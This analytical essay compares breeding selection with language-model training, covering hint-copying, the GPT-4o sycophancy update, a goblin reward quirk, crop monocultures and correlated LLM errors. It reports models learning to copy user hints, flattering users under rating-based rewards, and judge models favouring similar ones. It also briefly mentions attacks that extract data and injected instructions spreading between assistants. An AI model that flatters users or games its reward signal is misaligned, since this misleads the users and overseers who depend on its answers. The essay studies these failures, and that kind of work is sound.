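Drift can't explain this pattern, because the matched runs used the same questions and differed only in their hints. The pattern also differs somewhat from the Dalmatian's defect, because copying the hint produced correct answers in training, while the urate mutation does nothing to produce spots. A closer comparison is a sheepdog that wins trials by watching its handler instead of the sheep, and does badly when the handler makes a mistake.

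Soubki and colleagues added up the covariances over all 100 updates and compared the total with the measured change in the model's score. Averaged over three runs, the two differed by less than 0.033 in every condition. For a trait that is visible in the answer, the Price equation is true by algebra, so only sampling error could have separated the two figures. The close fit therefore shows only that about two thousand sampled answers per update are enough to track a trait.

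The calculation also requires the updated model, so it can explain a change that has already happened but can't forecast the next one. For this reason, Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting.

### Features inside the network

They also looked inside a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) while training it on school word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to particular kinds of text. They followed 15 features over 20 updates. At the start, five had the strongest association with correct answers, five had the strongest with wrong answers, and five had almost no association with either.

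Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, those associated with wrong answers became less active, and unrelated features mostly stayed near their starting levels. For the ten features associated with correct or wrong answers, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98.

In those runs, the part of the network where the measurements were taken was frozen, which kept the second term of the equation at zero. When training could change the whole network, an update could also change how strongly an answer activated a feature. For one feature, this reversed the overall direction. In the first three updates, answers that activated it became more common, which raised its average by about 0.10. But the same answers also activated it less strongly than before, which lowered the average by about 0.15. Anyone who saw only the overall fall of 0.05 would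 have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

Chance probably had some effect as well. Under selection, one of the unrelated features fell by 0.14 in the first run, 0.01 in the second and 0.04 in the third. Drift added to a small real effect would produce uneven results like these.

Both models were small, and both experiments rewarded correct answers. The breeder's warning is about people's taste, so evidence for it has to come from models that people rewarded for being likeable.

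### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI found such evidence by accident. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

At the time, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, including one called Nerdy, whose playful style OpenAI had rewarded in training. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly eighty times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI then compared answers to the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward scored answers with a goblin or gremlin higher than answers without one.

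Nobody set out to reward goblins. They may have hitchhiked on playfulness, if playful answers scored well and happened to contain more goblins, or the reward may have responded to the creatures themselves. OpenAI leans towards the second explanation, writing that it had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again would be a better test than comparing different answers.

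Mentions of goblins also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy setting, where the reward never applied. This looks more like pleiotropy, in which a single genetic change has several apparently unrelated effects, than like two neighbouring genes on a chromosome. The same network writes answers in every setting, so a change that makes it more likely to write "goblin" in one setting can carry over to the others. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, and thinks that reusing the models' own answers as training data reinforced the pattern.

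OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The model used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming tool.

### The GPT-4o update

Goblins are mostly harmless, but the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 was not. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

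OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company's first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has not published figures for how much each change contributed, so the importance of the ratings is uncertain.

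OpenAI's automated tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' doubts.

Whether this was hitchhiking depends on whether users were choosing the flattery itself. In 1982, the biologist Malte Andersson answered a similar question about long-tailed widowbirds, African birds whose breeding males have tail feathers about half a metre long. He glued extra feathers onto some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. This suggests that long tails contributed to mating success because females chose them, although Soubki and colleagues use the widowbird to illustrate a trait that accompanies success without causing it.

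The equivalent test for GPT-4o would show people two answers with the same content, one with flattery added. OpenAI does not report such a test, but its account of user feedback suggests that many people would prefer the flattering answer. If so, the sycophancy was more like the bulldog's muzzle, which was itself harmful and which people selected because they liked it, than like the Dalmatian's urate defect. Some of the worst effects may still have been hitchhikers. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a warm, supportive reply may not want encouragement to make a rash decision.

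The two kinds of trait need different remedies. Breeders removed the urate defect by producing dogs that had the spots without it. This does not work for a trait people like, because they will keep selecting it. The Norwegian bulldog club had to exclude popular dogs from breeding if they could not breathe properly, and a company with a sycophantic model similarly has to overrule some of its users' ratings. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and hold back models for behavioural problems even if users liked the models.

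### The farm foxes

Soubki and colleagues compare their results to an experiment in which people also selected for friendliness. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. In the usual account, some of their descendants also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails within about ten generations. If selection for tameness caused those changes, they would be a striking example of hitchhiking.

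Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) explain in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that the evidence is weaker than the usual account suggests. Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes and bred from those that reacted least fearfully to a hand in their cage. Their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s, so they were not wild foxes. The Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their foxes had floppy ears. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur-industry promoter holding one of these Canadian foxes in his arms. In 1928, the promoter supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia.

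The traits were not equally common in Belyaev's foxes either.

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White markings | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears are probably the experiment's best-known result, but they were very rare in both groups. White markings and curled tails were much more common in the tame foxes. White markings existed before the experiment, but they may still have spread by hitchhiking, since selection can only spread a trait that some animals already have.

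A better objection is that Lord and colleagues found no data on whether the tamer foxes within the selected group were the ones with white markings or curled tails. Without such data, nobody can show that these traits covaried with breeding success, as the Price equation requires.

Both differences have other possible explanations. Foxes raise their tails when they are excited, so a curled tail may be part of how a friendly fox behaves. The researchers could also see the foxes' coats and may have favoured spotted ones without meaning to. Genetic drift could also have played a part because the population was small. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that only about 5% of males and 20% of females bred in each generation, though the researchers periodically brought in foxes from other farms to limit drift and inbreeding.

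Biologists still disagree about how much selecting for tameness changes other traits. *The domestication of the larynx* defends the fox result and cites a similar experiment that started with wild-caught rats. Lord and colleagues reply that those rats had already been living close to people. *Defining the domestication syndrome* accepts some of the criticism about the foxes' origins but argues that domesticated animals share a small core of traits, though it finds little evidence that pleiotropy is the cause. A later letter by Lord, Larson and Karlsson, *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, points to a large study of dogs that did not find the expected links between appearance and behaviour.

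The foxes are therefore a doubtful precedent for hitchhiking in language models, but the experiments on those models don't depend on the foxes. Soubki and colleagues could measure their model before training and train identical copies with different hints. Belyaev kept an unselected group for comparison, but he couldn't start again from the same 130 foxes to see whether the white markings appeared again.

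### What a developer can do that a breeder cannot

Recessive diseases, which healthy dogs can carry unnoticed, have no direct counterpart in AI. Models have no paired chromosomes, so the formula for how inbreeding raises the rate of these diseases does not apply to them.

A model can still have a hidden fault if nobody has tried the prompts that expose it. The model that copied hints would have looked excellent to anyone who gave it only correct hints. But developers can usually check for such faults faster than breeders can. Soubki and colleagues needed only a few hundred questions with wrong hints, whereas a breeder without a DNA test may have to mate two dogs and wait to see whether their puppies become ill.

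Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, find the comparison with breeding encouraging. Breeders chose which behaviour to reward and where their dogs would live, and most dogs now get on well with people. AI developers have similar control over training and a more precise method.

A breeder has to accept or reject a whole animal, then wait for a better combination of genes to turn up. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, calculates how each parameter affects the score and adjusts all of them slightly to improve it. Once developers can measure an unwanted trait, they can subtract it from the score. Soubki and colleagues suggest doing this with

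new reward = reward for the task − λ × amount of the unwanted trait

where λ sets the size of the penalty. They did not test the idea, and their own experiment can illustrate a problem with it. When hints are right half the time, a model that cannot do the arithmetic earns an average of 0.50 by copying the hint and 0.17 by guessing another letter. A penalty of more than 0.33 for agreeing with the hint would stop the copying, but the model would then avoid correct hints as well as wrong ones.

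Another solution is to make hints no more accurate than chance during training. In the 25% runs, where agreeing with the user no longer correlated with being right, the model did not learn to copy the hints. Schaible's cross between a Dalmatian and a pointer worked similarly, but it took several generations.

Another reason for hope is that a language model can learn how flattery differs from helping someone, and training could use that knowledge. Dog breeders have nothing similar to work with, because a dog's genes contain no concept of a good companion. But a model that can explain what is wrong with flattery may still flatter people if training rewards it.

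Gradient descent can reduce an unwanted trait only if someone thinks to measure it. In April 2025, OpenAI had research projects on related problems, but none had become a test that GPT-4o had to pass. OpenAI first checked for goblins because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to include the word. The precision of gradient descent can also help an unwanted trait spread, as when the arithmetic model learned to copy hints within 100 updates.

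Testing may also miss traits that cause harm only in new circumstances. A breeder can watch a dog in a home much like the one where it will live, but a more capable AI system may eventually have opportunities that no test reproduced, such as control over its own computers. A trait that seemed harmless in training could then matter a great deal. Copying hints looked harmless in the 90% runs because the hints were nearly always right.

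## Uniform crops, the Irish potato famine and shared failure in AI systems

Premise 3 of the breeder's warning is that a uniform population shares its weaknesses, so whatever defeats one member can defeat nearly all. The usual example is the Irish potato famine, but it supports the premise less clearly than people often assume.

### Potatoes grown as clones

Farmers usually grow potatoes from tubers, not from true seed. A tuber grows into a plant with the same genes as its parent, so every plant in a field of one variety belongs to the same clone. Heterozygosity (H) can still be high in such a field, because potatoes carry four copies of each gene and those copies can differ within a plant. If a clone has two copies of one variant and two of another, a field of these identical plants has H = 0.5 for that gene.

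Ireland's best-known potato clone was the Lumper, which gave heavy crops on poor soil with little manure. By the 1840s it was the main potato of the poor in much of the south and west. Farmers also grew varieties such as the Cup and the Apple, and the Lumper's exact share of the crop is uncertain. About three million of Ireland's eight and a half million people ate little besides potatoes.

*Phytophthora infestans*, a fungus-like organism called a water mould, causes late blight. In cool, wet weather its spores blow from plant to plant and kill the leaves. Rain washes spores into the soil, where they rot the tubers. According to *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans*, the disease appeared in the United States in 1843, near the ports of New York and Philadelphia. Two years later it was widely reported in Belgium, then spread through Europe to Ireland.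 It travels long distances mainly in infected seed tubers.

Historians usually estimate that Ireland lost about a third of its potatoes in 1845 and more than three-quarters in 1846. Blight did less damage in 1847, but the harvest was still small because families had planted so few potatoes. The disease returned in 1848. *The early days of late blight* (Birch and Cooke, 2013) puts the death toll at almost a million. Roughly another million people emigrated.

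### A single strain of blight

The pathogen was also a clone. In *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013) compared DNA from 11 dried plant specimens with DNA from 15 modern strains and concluded that one lineage, which they named HERB-1, caused the nineteenth-century epidemic and persisted for more than fifty years. *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* gives a genetic distance of only 0.013 between specimens from 1845 and 1889, whereas the distance between either specimen and US-1, a strain common in the twentieth century, is about 0.05.

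Saville, Martin and Ristaino (2016), in *Historic Late Blight Outbreaks Caused by a Widespread Dominant Lineage*, used a different set of DNA markers and found that one genotype, FAM-1, caused outbreaks in both the United States and Europe. FAM-1 appears to be the same lineage as HERB-1. It was most similar to the oldest specimens from Colombia and Central America, and later work has found it on six continents.

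The blight strain HERB-1 was a uniform population that thrived for half a century on uniform populations of potatoes. Uniformity leaves a population exposed to whatever exploits its weakness, but many years can pass before anything does. Another strain, US-1, eventually replaced HERB-1 outside Mexico. By then breeders had started to introduce resistance genes from wild relatives into potatoes, and *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* considers whether this drove HERB-1 to extinction.

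### What a mixture of varieties would have changed

*Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes* concludes that HERB-1, the blight strain that caused the famine, was probably not unusually virulent. It attributes the severity of the disease to the extreme susceptibility of nineteenth-century potatoes. The Lumper was only one of these, so growing more kinds of potato, the usual lesson drawn from the famine, may not have helped Ireland much.

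A mixture of susceptible varieties would have done little good. If Lumpers lose 90% of their crop and another variety loses 70%, a farmer who plants half of each still loses 80%. The varieties may differ in flavour, colour and thousands of genes, but only differences in resistance matter in an epidemic.

Resistant plants would have helped, partly by slowing the disease. Suppose each infected plant in a field of Lumpers infects ten others. If only a share s of the plants were susceptible, each infected plant would infect about 10 × s others. The outbreak shrinks only when that number is below one, so more than nine plants in ten would have to be resistant to stop it. With half the plants resistant, blight would still spread through most of the susceptible ones, but half the crop would survive.

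Irish farmers had no blight-resistant varieties to plant. Breeding for resistance expanded only at the beginning of the twentieth century, when breeders introduced genes such as R1 and R2 from wild relatives. Europe's potatoes already lacked adequate resistance before farmers chose the Lumper, so the choice of variety explains only part of the loss.

Grassland experiments also suggest that the type of variety matters more than the amount. Gepts (2023), in *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement*, describes an eleven-year American study in which plots with more plant species withstood a drought better and recovered more fully. Those plots were more likely to contain a drought-tolerant species. Later work found that the mix of functional types, such as legumes and grasses, had a greater effect on how the plots worked than the number of species did.

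### Why the harvest failure killed so many people

Blight caused Ireland's potato crop to fail, but it only partly explains the million deaths that followed. Belgium lost a much larger share of its potatoes than Ireland did in 1845, yet its deaths from the crisis numbered in the tens of thousands. Ireland's toll was higher partly because its second crop failure was far worse than its first, and partly because more of its people had nothing else to eat. Many labourers received a patch of potato ground as part of their wages and had little money to buy grain when the crop failed.

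Government policy mattered too. Robert Peel's government bought American maize in 1845 and sold it cheaply. After the larger failure of 1846, Lord John Russell's government relied mainly on private traders and public works, whose wages often did not cover the price of food. In the summer of 1847, soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The government closed them that autumn and left relief to the Irish Poor Law, which depended on local taxes from impoverished districts. Ireland exported food throughout the famine, although by 1847 it imported more grain than it exported.

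Historians disagree about how many lives a better policy would have saved, but few now treat the famine as a purely biological event. For premise 3, this means the death toll is a poor measure of the harm done by genetic uniformity. The crop failure became a famine because people depended on one food, the potato, and this would have happened even if they had grown ten equally susceptible varieties.

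### The 1970 corn blight

American maize is a clearer example. In 1970, southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15% of the US crop. Farmers were growing many different hybrids from competing seed companies, but about 85% of the acreage shared one inherited component.

To produce hybrid maize seed, a company plants two inbred lines side by side so that one pollinates the other. Each plant has male flowers in the tassel and female flowers in the ears, so the company must stop the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself. Companies used to hire large crews each summer to pull off the tassels by hand. Breeders then found that plants with "Texas cytoplasm" produced no working pollen, which made the crews unnecessary.

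Cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, contains mitochondria, which supply energy and have a little DNA of their own. Maize inherits its mitochondria from the seed-bearing parent, so every hybrid whose seed parent had Texas cytoplasm carried the same mitochondria, whichever line supplied the pollen. Genes from the pollen parent could restore the hybrids' fertility, so the plants in farmers' fields set grain normally.

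The Texas mitochondria contain a gene called T-urf13, whose protein causes the sterility. Race T, a strain of the blight fungus, produces a toxin that binds to this protein and opens holes in the mitochondrial membrane, which cuts off the cell's energy. Plants with ordinary cytoplasm don't make the protein, so the toxin hardly affects them. When a mutation disables the gene, the plant regains both its pollen and its resistance. Breeders therefore could not separate the labour-saving sterility from the weakness, whereas Schaible was able to separate the Dalmatian's spots from its urate defect.

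Researchers in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that maize with Texas cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to leaf blight, but American companies had not seen the problem at home. In the warm, wet summer of 1970, race T spread north from the Gulf states. Some southern farmers lost entire fields. The losses did not cause a famine, because most American maize fed livestock and people had plenty of other food. Seed companies still had lines with ordinary cytoplasm and went back to removing tassels.

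Average heterozygosity across the hybrids' nuclear genes would not have revealed the weakness, which was in the mitochondria. A crop could also have a shared weakness even though its overall diversity has increased. Schouten and colleagues warn that if most varieties owe their resistance to the same genes, a pathogen that overcomes it in one variety can attack the others. Diversity rose among the Dutch tomatoes they studied, but nearly all recent varieties carry the same introgression for resistance to tomato mosaic virus. Two varieties drawn at random have only a 13% chance of differing in whether they carry it.

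### The arithmetic of shared risk

Suppose a farmer has ten fields, each with a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If all ten share a weakness, they fail together or not at all. If their risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

The middle column of the table shows a mixed case. There is a 5% chance that an epidemic destroys every field. In years without an epidemic, each field has an independent 5.3% chance of failing, which brings each field's total risk to 10%.

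| | Shared weakness | Half the risk shared | Independent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of fields lost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing none | 90% | 55% | 35% |
| Chance of losing at least five | 10% | 5% | 0.16% |
| Chance of losing all ten | 10% | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |

The farmer loses one field on average in every case. With a shared weakness, she has more years with no losses, so uniform fields can look safer for a long time. Whether she should accept uniformity depends on how large a loss she can survive. If losing five fields would ruin her, uniformity makes ruin about sixty times as likely, though a large company with reserves might not care about such a loss.

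In the mixed case, making half of each field's risk independent only halves the chance of losing everything. Someone who counts ten varieties and assumes ten independent risks will therefore greatly underestimate that chance if even one serious threat affects them all.

The table also keeps each field's risk at 10%, which understates the danger of uniformity when the threat is a living organism. Race T could become common because most American fields were full of plants it could attack. Uniformity therefore increased both the chance of an epidemic and the number of fields it could destroy.

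Gepts cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which mixed planting reduced pest damage but slightly reduced yield, because other plants took some of the main crop's space. So a farmer who plants for an average year may reasonably prefer a uniform field.

### Forests planted for timber

German forestry is another common comparison. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) takes the example from the political scientist James Scott. From the eighteenth century, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with timber trees in regular rows and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and other countries copied the method. After several generations the soil had deteriorated, and the forests suffered more from disease and storms.

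Schmer-Galunder argues that AI development risks something similar if it optimises for a few measurable goals and encodes one dominant culture's worldview. Two things went wrong in the forests, though. The trees were similar and so shared weaknesses, as the maize did. The soil also deteriorated because the foresters had removed the plants and leaf litter that maintained it, and this would have happened even if every tree had carried different resistance genes.

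The forest example is therefore a better warning about discarding things whose value nobody measures than about correlated failure. Schmer-Galunder's claim that diverse systems are more resilient everywhere in nature is too strong, given the long success of the blight clone. Finding out whether AI systems share weaknesses requires comparing their failures directly.

### Narrow systems and similar systems

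A narrow AI system and a group of similar AI systems are different problems. Suppose ten companies each offer a model that draws only one kind of flower, and each company's kind is different. Then H is zero within each model but 0.9 across all ten. A customer with one model would soon get bored, but a fault in drawing roses would affect only one company.

Now suppose every model draws all ten kinds equally often. H is 0.9 both within each model and across all of them. Each customer gets plenty of variety, but the models are effectively identical, so they may share the same faults.

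If companies' users have different tastes, curated retraining can narrow each company's model without making the models more alike. The models do become more alike if the users share a taste or the companies train on one another's output. The collapse to airplanes in the experiments by Ferbach and colleagues is therefore evidence that one search can narrow, but not that widely used systems share a weakness.

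### How often language models make the same mistake

The most direct evidence of shared failure comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, which had results for 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

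Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reported the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

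The correction matters because two very accurate models often agree just by being right. In the simplest version of this measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also takes into account each model's choice of wrong answer and its confidence.

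These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and students also tend to choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. That would make the most accurate models look especially correlated.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong. If each model had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the odds of finding even one such question would be about one in eleven million. Some questions are harder than others, so this comparison also exaggerates how similar the models are. But it shows why people can't estimate the risk of a joint failure by multiplying the models' error rates.

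When models share the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a legal test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

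### Shared errors in hiring and judging

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a language model drawn at random from a pool, about 20% got none.

Some of that difference would exist even if the models judged perfectly, because the simulated firms were filling the same job and would reject some of the same people. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Peng and Garg suggesting that shared hiring algorithms can help applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people either way and applicants who get offers have more to choose from. But an applicant whom the models wrongly mark down has little chance of being judged differently by another firm.

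Similarity between models causes a different problem when one model judges another, as in some preference-driven searches. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's.

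Replacing a tired human judge with a model could therefore help a shared error spread. If the judging model has the same error as the model that generates the candidates, it will approve candidates with that error, and the next round will build on them.

### When models give the same answer to an open question

Models also give similar answers to questions with no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 language models open-ended questions and used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

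Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these similarity scores are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Two metaphors about time share a topic and a format, so they score as fairly similar even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. When the researchers measured pairs of answers with different ideas, the typical score was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of the original tests. The models do converge, but less than the original figures suggested.

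They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had not collected answers from people. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might often choose the river too.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked for single words to avoid the problem of measuring meaning. He gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When he asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

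He then compared 20 categories with older surveys of people. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of people's first answers. The surveys covered American students around 2004, and the procedures differed, so the comparison isn't exact. A broader sample of people would probably have given even more varied answers. When an earlier panel of 44 models had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian".

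The answers suggest that asking three models may be little better than asking one model three times, at least on questions like these. None of this shows that the models share a dangerous weakness. Nobody is harmed if every model names an oak, just as the potato farmer lost nothing because all his plants had white flowers.

### Droughts and pathogens

An exam question with a tempting wrong answer is more like a drought than like blight. It can mislead many models at once, but it doesn't spread from one to another or adapt to them. Changed conditions can cause serious failures of this kind. If Colombia rewrites a law after several models have finished training, they are all likely to give lawyers the old rule.

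An attacker who adapts is more like the race T fungus. Suppose a fraudster needs 100 hours to find a message that makes a company's AI assistant reveal customer records. If only one company uses a model with that weakness, the effort may not be worthwhile. If fifty companies do, the same 100 hours could expose all of them. As with the fungus, uniformity makes an attack both more likely and more damaging. The models don't have to be identical, because researchers have found that some attacks developed on freely available models also work on commercial ones.

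The comparison could be closer still for AI assistants that exchange messages, if a harmful instruction made one assistant pass it on to the next. The calculation for the potato field would then apply, so a mixture of systems would slow the spread only if enough of them ignored the instruction.

But uniform software is easier to repair than uniform crops. Once a company finds a flaw in a model, it can often correct every copy within days, whereas farmers in July 1970 could not replace the mitochondria in maize they had already planted. With ten different models, each would need its own correction.

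Variety can even help an attacker. If ten models have access to the same secret, and each has an independent 10% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If they share a single weakness, so that either all of them leak it or none do, the chance is 10%. Variety can therefore harm people who need every system to stay secure, even though it protects those who only need some of their systems to keep working.

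### How much of the likeness comes from preference training

Models could be alike because of shared ancestry, even without selection by human preference. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, and some also train on other models' output. To separate the effects of shared ancestry from those of selection, researchers compare versions of a model saved at different stages of its training.

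A base model has learned only to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate example answers to requests. Preference training comes next, often through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers ranked by people or models. A final stage of reinforcement learning may reward answers that pass a program's checks.

Parikh measured how often each version gave the most common answer among his 105 models.

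| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In the largest model, DPO accounted for 4 of the 34 percentage points gained, about an eighth. In OLMo 3 7B it accounted for about a third, and in Tülu it slightly reduced the likeness. Fine-tuning had the largest effect in all three, but part of that effect was just the model learning to answer the question, which base models do badly.

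The preference for common answers seems to come from even earlier. Parikh looked at the base models' probabilities instead of their written answers. The models already ranked the most common of about six candidate answers first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by changing the fine-tuning examples. They trained a Llama base model to write metaphors without showing it any about time, and it still most often compared time to a river. Adding one example of the river comparison made it much more frequent, but adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no effect. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change the model's answers.

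They also found that base models gave more uniform answers when the prompt opened with a cheerful phrase typical of an AI assistant. With that opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. So each base model already produced one metaphor most of the time before any preference training, although not always the same one.

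Other researchers give preference training a larger role. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often a model's ten answers to a factual question all meant the same thing. In one family of models, this happened on none of the questions for the base model, on 1.5% after fine-tuning and on 4% after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO is the cause, but the effect in that family was small. A Qwen model reached 28.5%, but Liu did not separate its training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two versions of a model that went through the same stages. One lost most of its variety in fine-tuning and the other in DPO.

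Those two studies measured variety within a model, so they provide little evidence about whether different models become more alike. The available evidence suggests that shared data and fine-tuning first make models similar, and that preference training usually adds modestly to that similarity. But human taste may also have influenced the models earlier, during fine-tuning, because developers choose the example answers, and some of those come from models already trained on people's preferences.

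Developers' later choices can also undo the similarity between models that share a base. Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census descend from the same base model. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while its successor did so in 7 and was among the three most unusual models in the census.

Shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors, but nobody has yet broken down the mistakes by training stage in the same way. In 1970, a farmer could at least have asked a seed company which cytoplasm its hybrids carried. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so a customer who wants a second model as a safeguard usually has to test both models on the same difficult questions and compare their mistakes.

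## When selection by taste produces more variety

Pigeon fanciers and dog breeders selected by taste for generations and ended up with more kinds of animal than they started with, including some unlike anything in the wild. This is the strongest objection to premise 1, the claim that repeated selection by taste removes variety.

### Darwin's pigeons

Charles Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic breeding, and his main example was the pigeon. The English carrier had a long beak, while the short-faced tumbler had one shaped like a finch's. Fantails had thirty or even forty tail feathers, whereas almost all other pigeons have twelve or fourteen. Darwin thought that an ornithologist who believed these birds were wild would classify them as at least twenty species. Yet he concluded that they all descended from the rock pigeon, partly because crosses between breeds sometimes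 brought back its blue plumage and barred wings.

Darwin also explained how one kind of bird could become many breeds. Fanciers, he wrote, "do not and will not admire a medium standard, but like extremes". If one fancier likes slightly longer beaks and another likes slightly shorter ones, the first breeds from the birds with the longest beaks and the second from those with the shortest. Neither keeps the birds in between, so after enough generations there are two breeds.

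Pigeon fanciers didn't have to want variety to produce it. Each wanted a loft full of birds with the right beak, and variety arose because they disagreed about which beak was right and kept their birds apart.

### Variation within and between breeds

Variation within a breed is how much its members differ from one another, and variation between breeds is how much the breeds' averages differ. If the breeds have equal numbers of members, the total variance in a measurement such as beak length is the average variance within breeds plus the variance of the breed averages.

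Suppose 50 genes affect beak length, and each has a long variant and a short one. A pigeon carries two copies of each gene, or 100 copies in all. Its beak is 10 mm long plus 0.1 mm for every long variant it carries. Two fanciers start with large flocks in which half the copies of every gene are long. One breeds for long beaks and the other for short ones. If the genes pass on independently and drift is negligible, the flocks change like this:

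| Stage | Long variants in the two flocks | Average beaks | Variance within flocks (mm²) | Variance between flocks (mm²) | H within flocks | H across both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% and 50% | 15 mm and 15 mm | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Midway | 90% and 10% | 19 mm and 11 mm | 0.09 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| End | 100% and 0% | 20 mm and 10 mm | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The total variance in beak length rises a hundredfold, even though each flock becomes completely uniform. The final beak lengths are also far outside the original range. At the start, about 95% of beaks measured between 14 and 16 mm, and the chance of hatching a bird with all 100 long variants was about 1 in 10³⁰.

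However, the fanciers only sorted existing gene variants into new combinations, so heterozygosity (H) across both flocks stays at 0.50. In real breeds, mutation adds a few variants, such as the extra gene copy that gives dachshunds their short legs, and drift removes some.

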